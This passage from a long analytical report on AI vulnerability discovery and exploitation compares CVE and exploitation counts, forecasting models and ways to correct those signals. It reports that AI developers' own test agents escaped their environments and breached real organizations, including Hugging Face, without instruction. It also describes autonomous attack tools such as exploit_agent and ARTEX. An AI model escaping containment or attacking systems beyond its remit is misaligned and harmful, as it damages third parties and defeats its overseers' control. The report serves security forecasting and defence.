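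### Google's and Rapid7's counts

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) concluded in September 2026 that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Help Net Security reports that GTIG recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. GTIG's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, and its count rose much more steeply.

| Organization | Period in 2026 | Newly exploited flaws | Monthly rate compared with 2025 |
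|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 | Up 12% |
| GTIG | January–August | 141 | Up 67% |
| CISA | January–late July | Not stated | No rise |
| Rapid7 (high and critical only) | July–September | 43 | Not stated |

CISA's row comes from The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Respectable sources can be cited both for and against the claim that exploitation has surged.

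The 141 flaws amount to 0.23 percent of the year's disclosures. Dividing the 127 from 2025 by Synack's CVE total gives 0.26 percent, so exploitation roughly kept pace with disclosure in GTIG's data. ITPro quotes GTIG as warning that vendors' disclosure schedules and individual campaigns can easily sway such small monthly counts.

GTIG's count of zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that August alone had 22. The other seven months averaged about nine. A few campaigns that each used several flaws could have caused the August spike.

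The number of exploited n-days, flaws that attackers exploited only after a patch, grew faster. If GTIG's totals include zero-days, its averages imply about 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from 2.6 to 6.6 a month. GTIG thinks attackers may be using language models to analyze patches, announcements and sample exploits, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

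GTIG's main example of attackers exploiting a flaw found by AI is CVE-2026-1731, which Hacktron's AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven days. They escalated their privileges, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. Attackers' interest in the flaw is unsurprising because Hacktron looks for serious flaws, and 25 of the 28 advisories in its *Advisories* are rated high or critical.

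In this case, discovery came before exploitation because the attackers learned where to look from the disclosure. The AI's discovery was therefore a cause of the attacks, but it is only weak evidence about the attackers' own tools. GTIG regards confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), the monitoring company GreyNoise saw a campaign against hundreds of organizations four days after two flaws in PaperCut servers became known, and the attackers probably had help from a language model. A count of AI-credited CVEs would include the BeyondTrust flaw and might well omit both PaperCut flaws, although the PaperCut attacks are better evidence of AI-assisted offense.

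Rapid7's figures suggest even faster exploitation. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation of high-severity flaws in the third quarter. This doesn't conflict with VulnCheck's median of 80 days, which covers flaws of every severity and age. The three-day average also leaves out recent flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet but will later.

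Public exploit code is a poor substitute for these counts. In the second quarter, the number of new flaws with such code rose 76 percent from a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026), a smaller increase than in severe disclosures, which doubled. Much of the code may not work, either. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of nonfunctional exploits appeared online after PHP's developers fixed two flaws on October 21. The curl project had a similar problem in 2025, when it received many invalid vulnerability reports.

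AI was an operational component in 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Christiaan Beek, who leads its intelligence work, said boards confuse the explosion in AI discovery with exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". The 8 percent is a share of reports, and it could understate AI use because investigators who find a working exploit often can't tell what wrote it. It could also overstate AI use because reports that mention AI attract more attention. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped with tactical decisions and execution. That description would also cover a criminal who picks a victim and leaves the break-in to an agent, which is close to autonomous offense.

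### Break-ins by AI systems

Several intrusions are more direct evidence of autonomous offense than any count of vulnerabilities. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected in September. By its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude to attack selected organizations, and Claude did most of the work while people made a few key decisions.

The next two cases came from AI developers' own tests. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations, going back to April, without needing complex flaws. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped their test environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Nobody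 had told them to attack Hugging Face, which makes this the clearest case on record of autonomous offense in the narrow sense of acting without human direction. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because they don't have an AI developer's unreleased models or computing budget.

Criminals had started to automate more of their work by the second quarter of 2026, when Mandiant investigated an attacker who had entered an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed network addresses by themselves. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which describes the case, also reports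 that as of early September GTIG had not yet observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild.

Ten weeks later, GTIG reported one. On an exposed server, it found a program called exploit_agent that was connected to several language models. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for planting webshells, which let an attacker control a web server remotely.

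NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google neither said how many victims exploit_agent had nor established that one of its exploits had led to the stolen data. A comment in the operator's configuration file calls the program a "pilot". GTIG found a system that attacks on its own, but outsiders can't tell how often it succeeds or whether it does anything after getting in.

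Other tools cover more stages of an intrusion. ARTEX is an open-source framework that coordinates agents through scanning, gaining entry, moving through the network and completing a goal. It was built for authorized security testing, but the FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and others. Even so, GTIG doesn't think sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks have arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that GTIG expects them within three to six months.

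### Did discovery come first?

The order of events depends on which record and which attack one compares.

| Date | Discovery records | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | XBOW leads HackerOne's US leaderboard | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign |
| February–March 2026 | Vulnerability reports and severe CVEs start to surge | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Earliest of the break-ins by Anthropic's models |
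| May 2026 | | GTIG reports a zero-day exploit probably written with AI |
| April–June 2026 | Severe CVEs at notable organizations reach three times the old record | Six-hour credential theft |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face |
| July–September 2026 | Monthly CVEs rise from 9,757 to 14,924 | Attackers adopt ARTEX; GTIG finds exploit_agent |

XBOW's ranking preceded Anthropic's detection of the espionage campaign by about three months. The same general advance, agents that could use hacking tools and learn from the results, probably made both the ranking and the campaign possible. Someone who saw the leaderboard in June 2025 and predicted AI intrusions within a year would have been right. But one case doesn't establish a typical lead time, and three months is so short that the attackers were probably already preparing while XBOW was climbing the leaderboard.

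The CVE total was a worse leading indicator. It began to rise sharply about five months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, so it lagged that attack. The rise came some months before exploit_agent and the spread of ARTEX, and at roughly the same time as the break-ins by the developers' own models.

The dates of attacks are uncertain too. GTIG learned of exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and a similar mistake had exposed a credential-harvesting system that GTIG described in September. More careful operators may have started earlier. The change between GTIG's September and November reports could reflect new behavior by attackers or a lucky find by investigators.

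Many intrusions depend little on new flaws. GTIG writes that the frameworks still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, and that the change is in speed and scale. In the second quarter, tricks such as fake CAPTCHA pages that persuade people to run malicious commands accounted for 31.8 percent of Rapid7's incident response cases. An agent that logs in with a stolen password does not add to CVE counts, even if it then moves through the network skillfully.

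Exploit_agent links the two records in another way, because it works from patches. When defenders find and fix more flaws in popular web applications, such a program has more patches to use, even if its models stay the same. A surge in AI-found CVEs can therefore lead to a surge in automated attacks, at least against users who install fixes slowly.

### Patched first, or not yet seen

The rate of exploitation might be low because flaws are being fixed before attackers can use them. Suppose AI tools find 100 flaws, ten of which attackers would have discovered and used. If vendors fix all 100 and users install the fixes in time, no attacks follow. A forecaster who compares the finds with the attacks will conclude that the finds did not predict attacks, even though they prevented attacks on ten of the flaws.

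Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in Chrome's July update, according to The Business Times, so defenders had a fix ready when most of these became public. In 2025, Big Sleep found a SQLite flaw that Google's analysts had been unable to identify themselves, although they had seen signs of a coming attack, Techzine reports.

In May 2026, Google's GTIG stopped a planned mass attack by criminals who had probably used AI to develop their exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source website administration tool, though it still required a valid username and password. The Insider's *Google впервые зафиксировала использование AI для создания эксплойта уязвимости «нулевого дня»* describes signs that a language model wrote the exploit, including tutorial-style comments and an invented CVSS score. Google warned the tool's developers before the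 attack began. If the attack had gone ahead, the flaw would have entered the statistics as another exploited zero-day, possibly with no sign of AI's role.

Prevention can't explain everything, because a patch protects only those who install it. Cybernews reports Microsoft figures that put the median time to patch at about two weeks for Windows workstations, more than a month for Windows servers and over ten weeks for Linux servers. Network appliances can go more than a year without a patch. Attackers who need three days therefore have plenty of time to exploit most of these systems before they are patched.

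A rough test is to compare products that users patch quickly with those they patch slowly. If patching were the main constraint on attackers, exploitation should have grown most in network edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways. VulnCheck counted 191 exploited flaws in these devices in 2025, or 22 percent of the total. In the first half of 2026 it counted nearly 70, or just under 14 percent, which is more than a quarter below the 2025 half-yearly average. Exploited flaws in content management systems roughly doubled by the same measure, to about 165, but WordPress companies watch those systems unusually closely. The result doesn't favor the patching explanation, though a proper test would have to match vendors' new disclosures to each group.

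Attackers may not need many flaws. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 vulnerabilities disclosed since 1999 to real attacks. A gang that can already enter a thousand companies through one unpatched gateway gains little from a second way in. More capable agents might therefore attack more victims through the same flaws, which would hardly change the number of exploited CVEs. The PaperCut campaign, for example, involved hundreds of organizations but would add only two entries to a list of exploited flaws.

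A delayed effect is most plausible for the flaws published since June. VulnCheck's data end on June 30, just as the CVE total began its steepest climb. In its latest count, 30 percent of the exploited flaws were more than a year old. GTIG's later figures include the August jump. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested in ITPro that governments and exploit brokers may be using AI to find many zero-days and keeping them secret. He thinks it more likely that the models aren't good enough yet, given how many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws.

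Delay and secrecy are hard to disprove, but the delay explanation can be tested in the summer of 2027, when CVEs from the summer of 2026 will be a year old. If attackers have exploited no more of them by then than they had of the 2025 flaws at the same age, late exploitation will no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

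## Correcting the signals and using them in forecasts

It is too early to know how many of the flaws published in the summer of 2026 attackers will exploit, but one forecast based on vulnerability records can already be checked. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit, predicts how many CVEs will appear each year. In June 2026 it raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000. In Epoch AI's table, the total passed that number in September and reached 100,928 by November 21.

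### FIRST's two predictions

FIRST's February forecast had a median of 59,427 CVEs and a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST (2026) explained that it had built the model to cover the range of possible outcomes, even if that made the central number somewhat less accurate. The interval extends further above the median than below it because publication patterns changed abruptly in 2017 and 2018. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that FIRST considered 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible".

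The June revision came from a simpler model. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) names Jerry Gamblin and Éireann Leverett as its authors, and the figures match those on a page Gamblin published in May. Gamblin fitted exponential smoothing to daily CVE counts from January 2020 to April 2026. In its simplest form, the method updates an estimated level with each new count:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

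The forecast extends the latest level into the future, along with any trend or seasonal pattern. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the level responds to new data. With α at 0.3, a jump from 4,000 to 6,000 CVEs a month raises the level to only 4,600 in the first month.

| Month of 2026 | Projected | Published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 42% |
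| July | 5,761 | 9,757 | 69% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 123% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,924 | 160% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,004 | 194% |

The two columns are comparable because Gamblin and Epoch AI both use the CVE Program's repository and date entries by publication. Their totals for January to April differ by only 28 (20,293 and 20,265). Other counts agree closely enough. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 100,222 from VulnCheck on November 13 and 97,664 from the counting site CVE.ICU the next morning, a difference of less than 3%.

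FIRST's February prediction is less clear. Gamblin writes that the year was running 46 percent above the February forecast, but he measures this against a full-year total of 43,757 and doesn't mention the median of 59,427. The June revision was only 10 percent above that median. The February interval has also held up better than the June number. If CNAs keep publishing at November's rate of about 576 a day, the total will pass the top of the interval around December 20.

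Gamblin had warned that his projection assumed "the current publication regime persists". He also expected AI-assisted auditing to become structurally significant in the second half of the year, which was a reason to doubt that assumption. His model couldn't account for this because it was based only on past counts, and a new tool's finds affect those counts only after triage and embargoes.

Watching the AI credits wouldn't have helped. In the spring, Gamblin put AI-discovered CVEs at less than 1 percent of the total. By November 9, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which Cornelißen puts at about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Yet Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI search is behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

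When tools are changing, a forecaster can write down separate scenarios and decide in advance which future figure will distinguish them. In May, one scenario might have followed Gamblin's projection of about 66,000 CVEs for the year. Another might have assumed that the monthly count would grow 15 percent a month from April's 5,650, for a yearly total of about 109,000. The first implies 5,498 CVEs for June and the second 7,472. The actual figure was 7,815, so by early July the faster scenario clearly fit better. The 15 percent rate was chosen with hindsight, and actual growth from April to October was about 20 percent a month. FIRST had promised quarterly updates, but the monthly error grew from 42 to 160 percent within a single quarter.

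Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST also told teams that maintain code to expect roughly double the work, and teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load through the end of the year. FIRST reached this by counting only flaws on CISA's exploited list or with a score above 10 percent on EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Gamblin expected only 47 of the 7,773 CVEs he forecast for GitHub from May to December to meet either condition. APNIC adds that vendors were putting more fixes into each release without releasing more often.

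This looked right through the summer. CISA's list still showed no rise in late July. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, had 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of the year, or 84 a month. VulnCheck alone had averaged 74 a month in 2025.

The autumn figures are harder to reconcile with a steady load. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list by mid-November. Since 495 came in the first half, the monthly rate has more than doubled, from about 83 to about 190. Some of the additions may be old attacks that VulnCheck has only now documented. But Clubic describes the exploited share as stable at about 1.4 percent, and since the total has doubled, that means twice as many exploited flaws. Help Net Security's summary of the forecast has the same problem, because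 it pairs a flat patching burden with a steady share.

The number of flaws is also an incomplete measure of defenders' workload. An administrator who installs one monthly Microsoft update does much the same work whether it fixes 100 flaws or more than 1,000, as November's did. The burden also depends on how much time defenders have to respond. Clubic reports that VulnCheck published flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and its decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after the entries appeared in the National Vulnerability Database.

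### How analysts have used the records

Few forecasting questions use these records directly. One, on the play-money betting site Manifold, is *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*. It resolves to yes if a CVE report credits an AI agent with such a find before 2027. Traders gave it a 90 percent chance, while the person who wrote the question estimated about 55 percent. The rules exclude practice targets and cases where AI assisted a human. But CVE credits don't record how autonomous a discovery was, so how the question resolves could depend on how someone filled in a form.

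A better forecasting question would specify the code, the budget and who judges the result. One example is whether an AI system given $10,000 of computing and no help after it starts will find a flaw in a named version of OpenSSL that the OpenSSL maintainers rate as high severity.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes closer to this standard by treating exploit development and vulnerability discovery separately. Its index for exploit development combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working exploits. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

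Top models had already nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it turned to CVE counts. High and critical CVEs from its 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI didn't treat this as proof of greater skill, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, but recognizing a flaw in lines someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

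Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities probably because it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better. Those strengths would raise the share of its reports that maintainers accept more than the share of flaws it detects. Anthropic's scanner later reported dozens of ordinary curl bugs as vulnerabilities, which is a reason to doubt the claim about severity. Epoch AI also predicted that if such models became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

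Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote that analysis, considers its implications in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. He writes that searching for flaws used to take so much labor that defenders and attackers each examined only a small part of the world's software. They rarely found the same flaws, so attackers could use most of what they found. AI allows defenders to search nearly everything, and if they find all the flaws first, attackers have no zero-days left.

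The argument depends on how far the two searches overlap. If attackers find a share *a* of N flaws and defenders independently find a share *d*, attackers are left with

usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d)

With 10,000 flaws, this gives the following.

| Defenders find | Attackers find | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 475 |
| 75% | 5% | 125 |
| 75% | 75% | 1,875 |
| 95% | 95% | 475 |

If both sides get much better at finding flaws and their finds are independent, attackers gain a great deal at first and are back where they started only when each side finds 95 percent of the flaws. Chauvin's optimism is therefore justified only if defenders find nearly all the flaws or the two sides find mostly the same ones. In a footnote, he says he expects two parties who run the same model on the same code to find much the same flaws. But he also notes that attackers deliberately looked at code that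 fuzzers hadn't covered, and they could do the same with code that defenders' models haven't covered.

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He infers that no later model will find as many old flaws. He acknowledges that the estimate is a guess, but others can check it. If he is right, all later searches of the same versions of the code should find, combined, only 25 to 43 percent as many severe flaws as have already been found.

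Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough, because every patch reveals a flaw to attackers before many users have installed it. He also expects AI to close the gap between the number of flaws attackers could exploit and the number they do exploit. In 2025 there were about 17 critical CVEs for every addition to CISA's list (4,000 against 240). The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI's table has almost 11,000 critical CVEs for 2026 by November 21, so CISA would have had to add nearly three times as many flaws as in 2025 to keep the ratio at 17. This is only weak evidence against Chauvin's prediction, because he set no date for the change.

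Schneier (2026) predicted on September 14 that the number of vulnerabilities would keep rising and then fall as AI systems ran out of them. He said the height of the peak, its timing and the speed of the decline were unknown. October's higher total fits the predicted rise, but no count could refute the predicted fall because he gave no date for it.

### Weighing one signal against another

A signal is strong evidence for a capability if it is much likelier when the capability exists than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

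odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal if the capability exists ÷ chance of the signal if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AI systems can find serious flaws in well-tested software without expert help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Signal | Chance if capable | Chance if not | Ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
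| Leaderboard win | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 44% |
| Find in heavily tested code on a fixed budget | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |

A leaderboard win multiplies the starting odds by 1.8, to 5.4 to 7, or 44 percent. It is weak evidence because a well-funded company with a mediocre system has a fair chance of winning by picking easy targets and filing many reports. The second signal multiplies the starting odds by nine, to 27 to 7, or 79 percent, because a fixed budget and heavily tested code rule out both methods.

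The fixed-budget test is the better signal, but selective publicity can make it much weaker. Suppose ten teams run the test and only those that succeed announce it. If no system has the capability, each still has a 10 percent chance of a lucky find, so the chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the systems are capable, an announcement is almost certain. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 1.5, and the forecaster's belief should rise only to 40 percent, less than after the leaderboard win. Registering the tests in advance would avoid this and make failures informative. With these numbers, one registered failure would lower the forecaster's belief to below 5 percent.

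A forecaster who is confident that AI systems can find such flaws may still doubt that they can carry out a whole intrusion. Suppose the forecaster gives them a 50 percent chance of being able to do so if they can find such flaws, and 10 percent if they can't. Before any signal, the forecaster's probability of autonomous offense is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 percent. It rises to 27 percent after the leaderboard win and to 42 percent after the fixed-budget find.

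Multiplying the ratios of several signals is valid only if each adds new information. The Firefox flaws, the old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and part of the jump in CVEs from large vendors all came from one model, Mythos Preview, and largely from one funded program. A forecaster who counts three such signals at a ratio of 1.8 each reaches 71 percent. But the first signal already shows that a developer has released a model and paid for a large search, which makes the other two likely whether or not the model has the capability in question. If the second and third signals each have a probability of 0.95 when the model has the capability and 0.9 when it does not, the forecast reaches only 46 percent. Similar results from another laboratory's model, run by different people on different code, would justify a much larger update.

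### Corrections and the data they need

The most valuable correction is to divide the number of flaws found by the number of targets searched and the money spent. If a company finds 300 flaws for $3 million one year and 500 for $10 million the next, its count rises by two-thirds but its flaws found per dollar fall by half. Almost nobody publishes these figures, though DARPA has reported an average cost per task. Anthropic and OpenAI could report how much computing power their partners used, and the partners could report how much code they searched.

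Even good cost figures would depend on more than the model. At a CVE Program forum on July 30 (CVE Program, 2026), Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said results depend heavily on the harness, the software and instructions around a model. The cost per find also rises as the easy flaws run out, so a fair comparison between years has to use the same earlier version of the code.

Weighting by severity and exploitability is easier, because CVSS and EPSS scores are public. Adding up the flaws' EPSS probabilities gives the number expected to be exploited. A hundred flaws at 1 percent each add one to the total, while five at 40 percent add two. CVSS scores are less reliable weights. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially if someone asks a model for a number without making it assess each criterion.

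EPSS has a different weakness because it depends on what attackers have done before. If AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that used to take too much labor, the scores will be too low until those attacks show up in the data. Adding up scores also misses attacks that chain bugs together. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine several low-severity bugs into a serious exploit. CVE records rarely show such links, though Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys urged the forum to include them.

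The type of flaw is an unreliable substitute, because discounting all memory errors would discard some of the finds that matter most. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 AI-discovered CVEs with 1,654 "weaponized" ones for the security company Securin. Memory corruption was one-sixth as common in the weaponized group, yet the AI-discovered memory flaws were moving to exploitation faster. Securin's weaponized group is 4 percent of the 40,323 CVEs it examined, about three times VulnCheck's exploited share, so "weaponized" probably covers more than confirmed attacks.

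To account for human involvement, a forecaster can record whether a person or an AI agent chose the target, found the flaw, proved it and decided to report it. In a forecast of attacks, human help with the proof should count for a lot, but human choice of the target should count for little, since criminals choose their own targets. The CVE Program could add optional fields for these four steps, but only the finders would know what to enter, and outsiders could check the entries only if the finders released their agents' logs.

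Forecasters can find the age of a flaw in the version history of most open-source projects. Age is a poor measure unless they also account for prior testing. For example, no fuzzing harness could reach the two-decade-old OpenSSL flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz records which code its fuzzers cover, and Chauvin notes that coverage is very low for many critical projects. An old flaw in well-covered code deserves more weight than an older one in code that nobody had tested. For closed software, only the vendors know what they tested and when the flaw entered the product.

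Independent rediscovery shows that more than one party can find a flaw. AISLE says another researcher reported one of the twelve OpenSSL flaws announced in January 2026, 33 days after AISLE had reported it. One is a minimum, since others may have found more of the flaws without reporting them. Vendors and bug bounty platforms have much better data in their duplicate reports. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that organizations sometimes find a flaw internally and receive an outside report of it months later. If vendors published both dates and the model each finder used, forecasters could estimate how long it takes someone else to find a flaw that a defender has found, and whether rediscovery requires the same model.

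The last correction is for reporting delay. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* counted 60 to 65 public CVEs with an AI credit, against more than 3,200 AI finds that their discoverers claimed but were still withholding. Epidemiologists face a similar delay with recent cases and estimate the true number this way:

estimated finds = published so far ÷ share usually published by this point

If 40 of May's finds are public after one month, and normally 10 percent are public by then, the estimate for May is 400. This method assumes that delays stay the same, but they changed in 2026 as maintainers' queues grew. Help Net Security also reports FIRST's warning that published counts often dip just because people were on vacation or ill. The catalogue gives publication dates but usually not the date a flaw was first reported, so forecasters can't calculate the delay for most flaws. CNAs could fix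 this by including that date when they publish each record.
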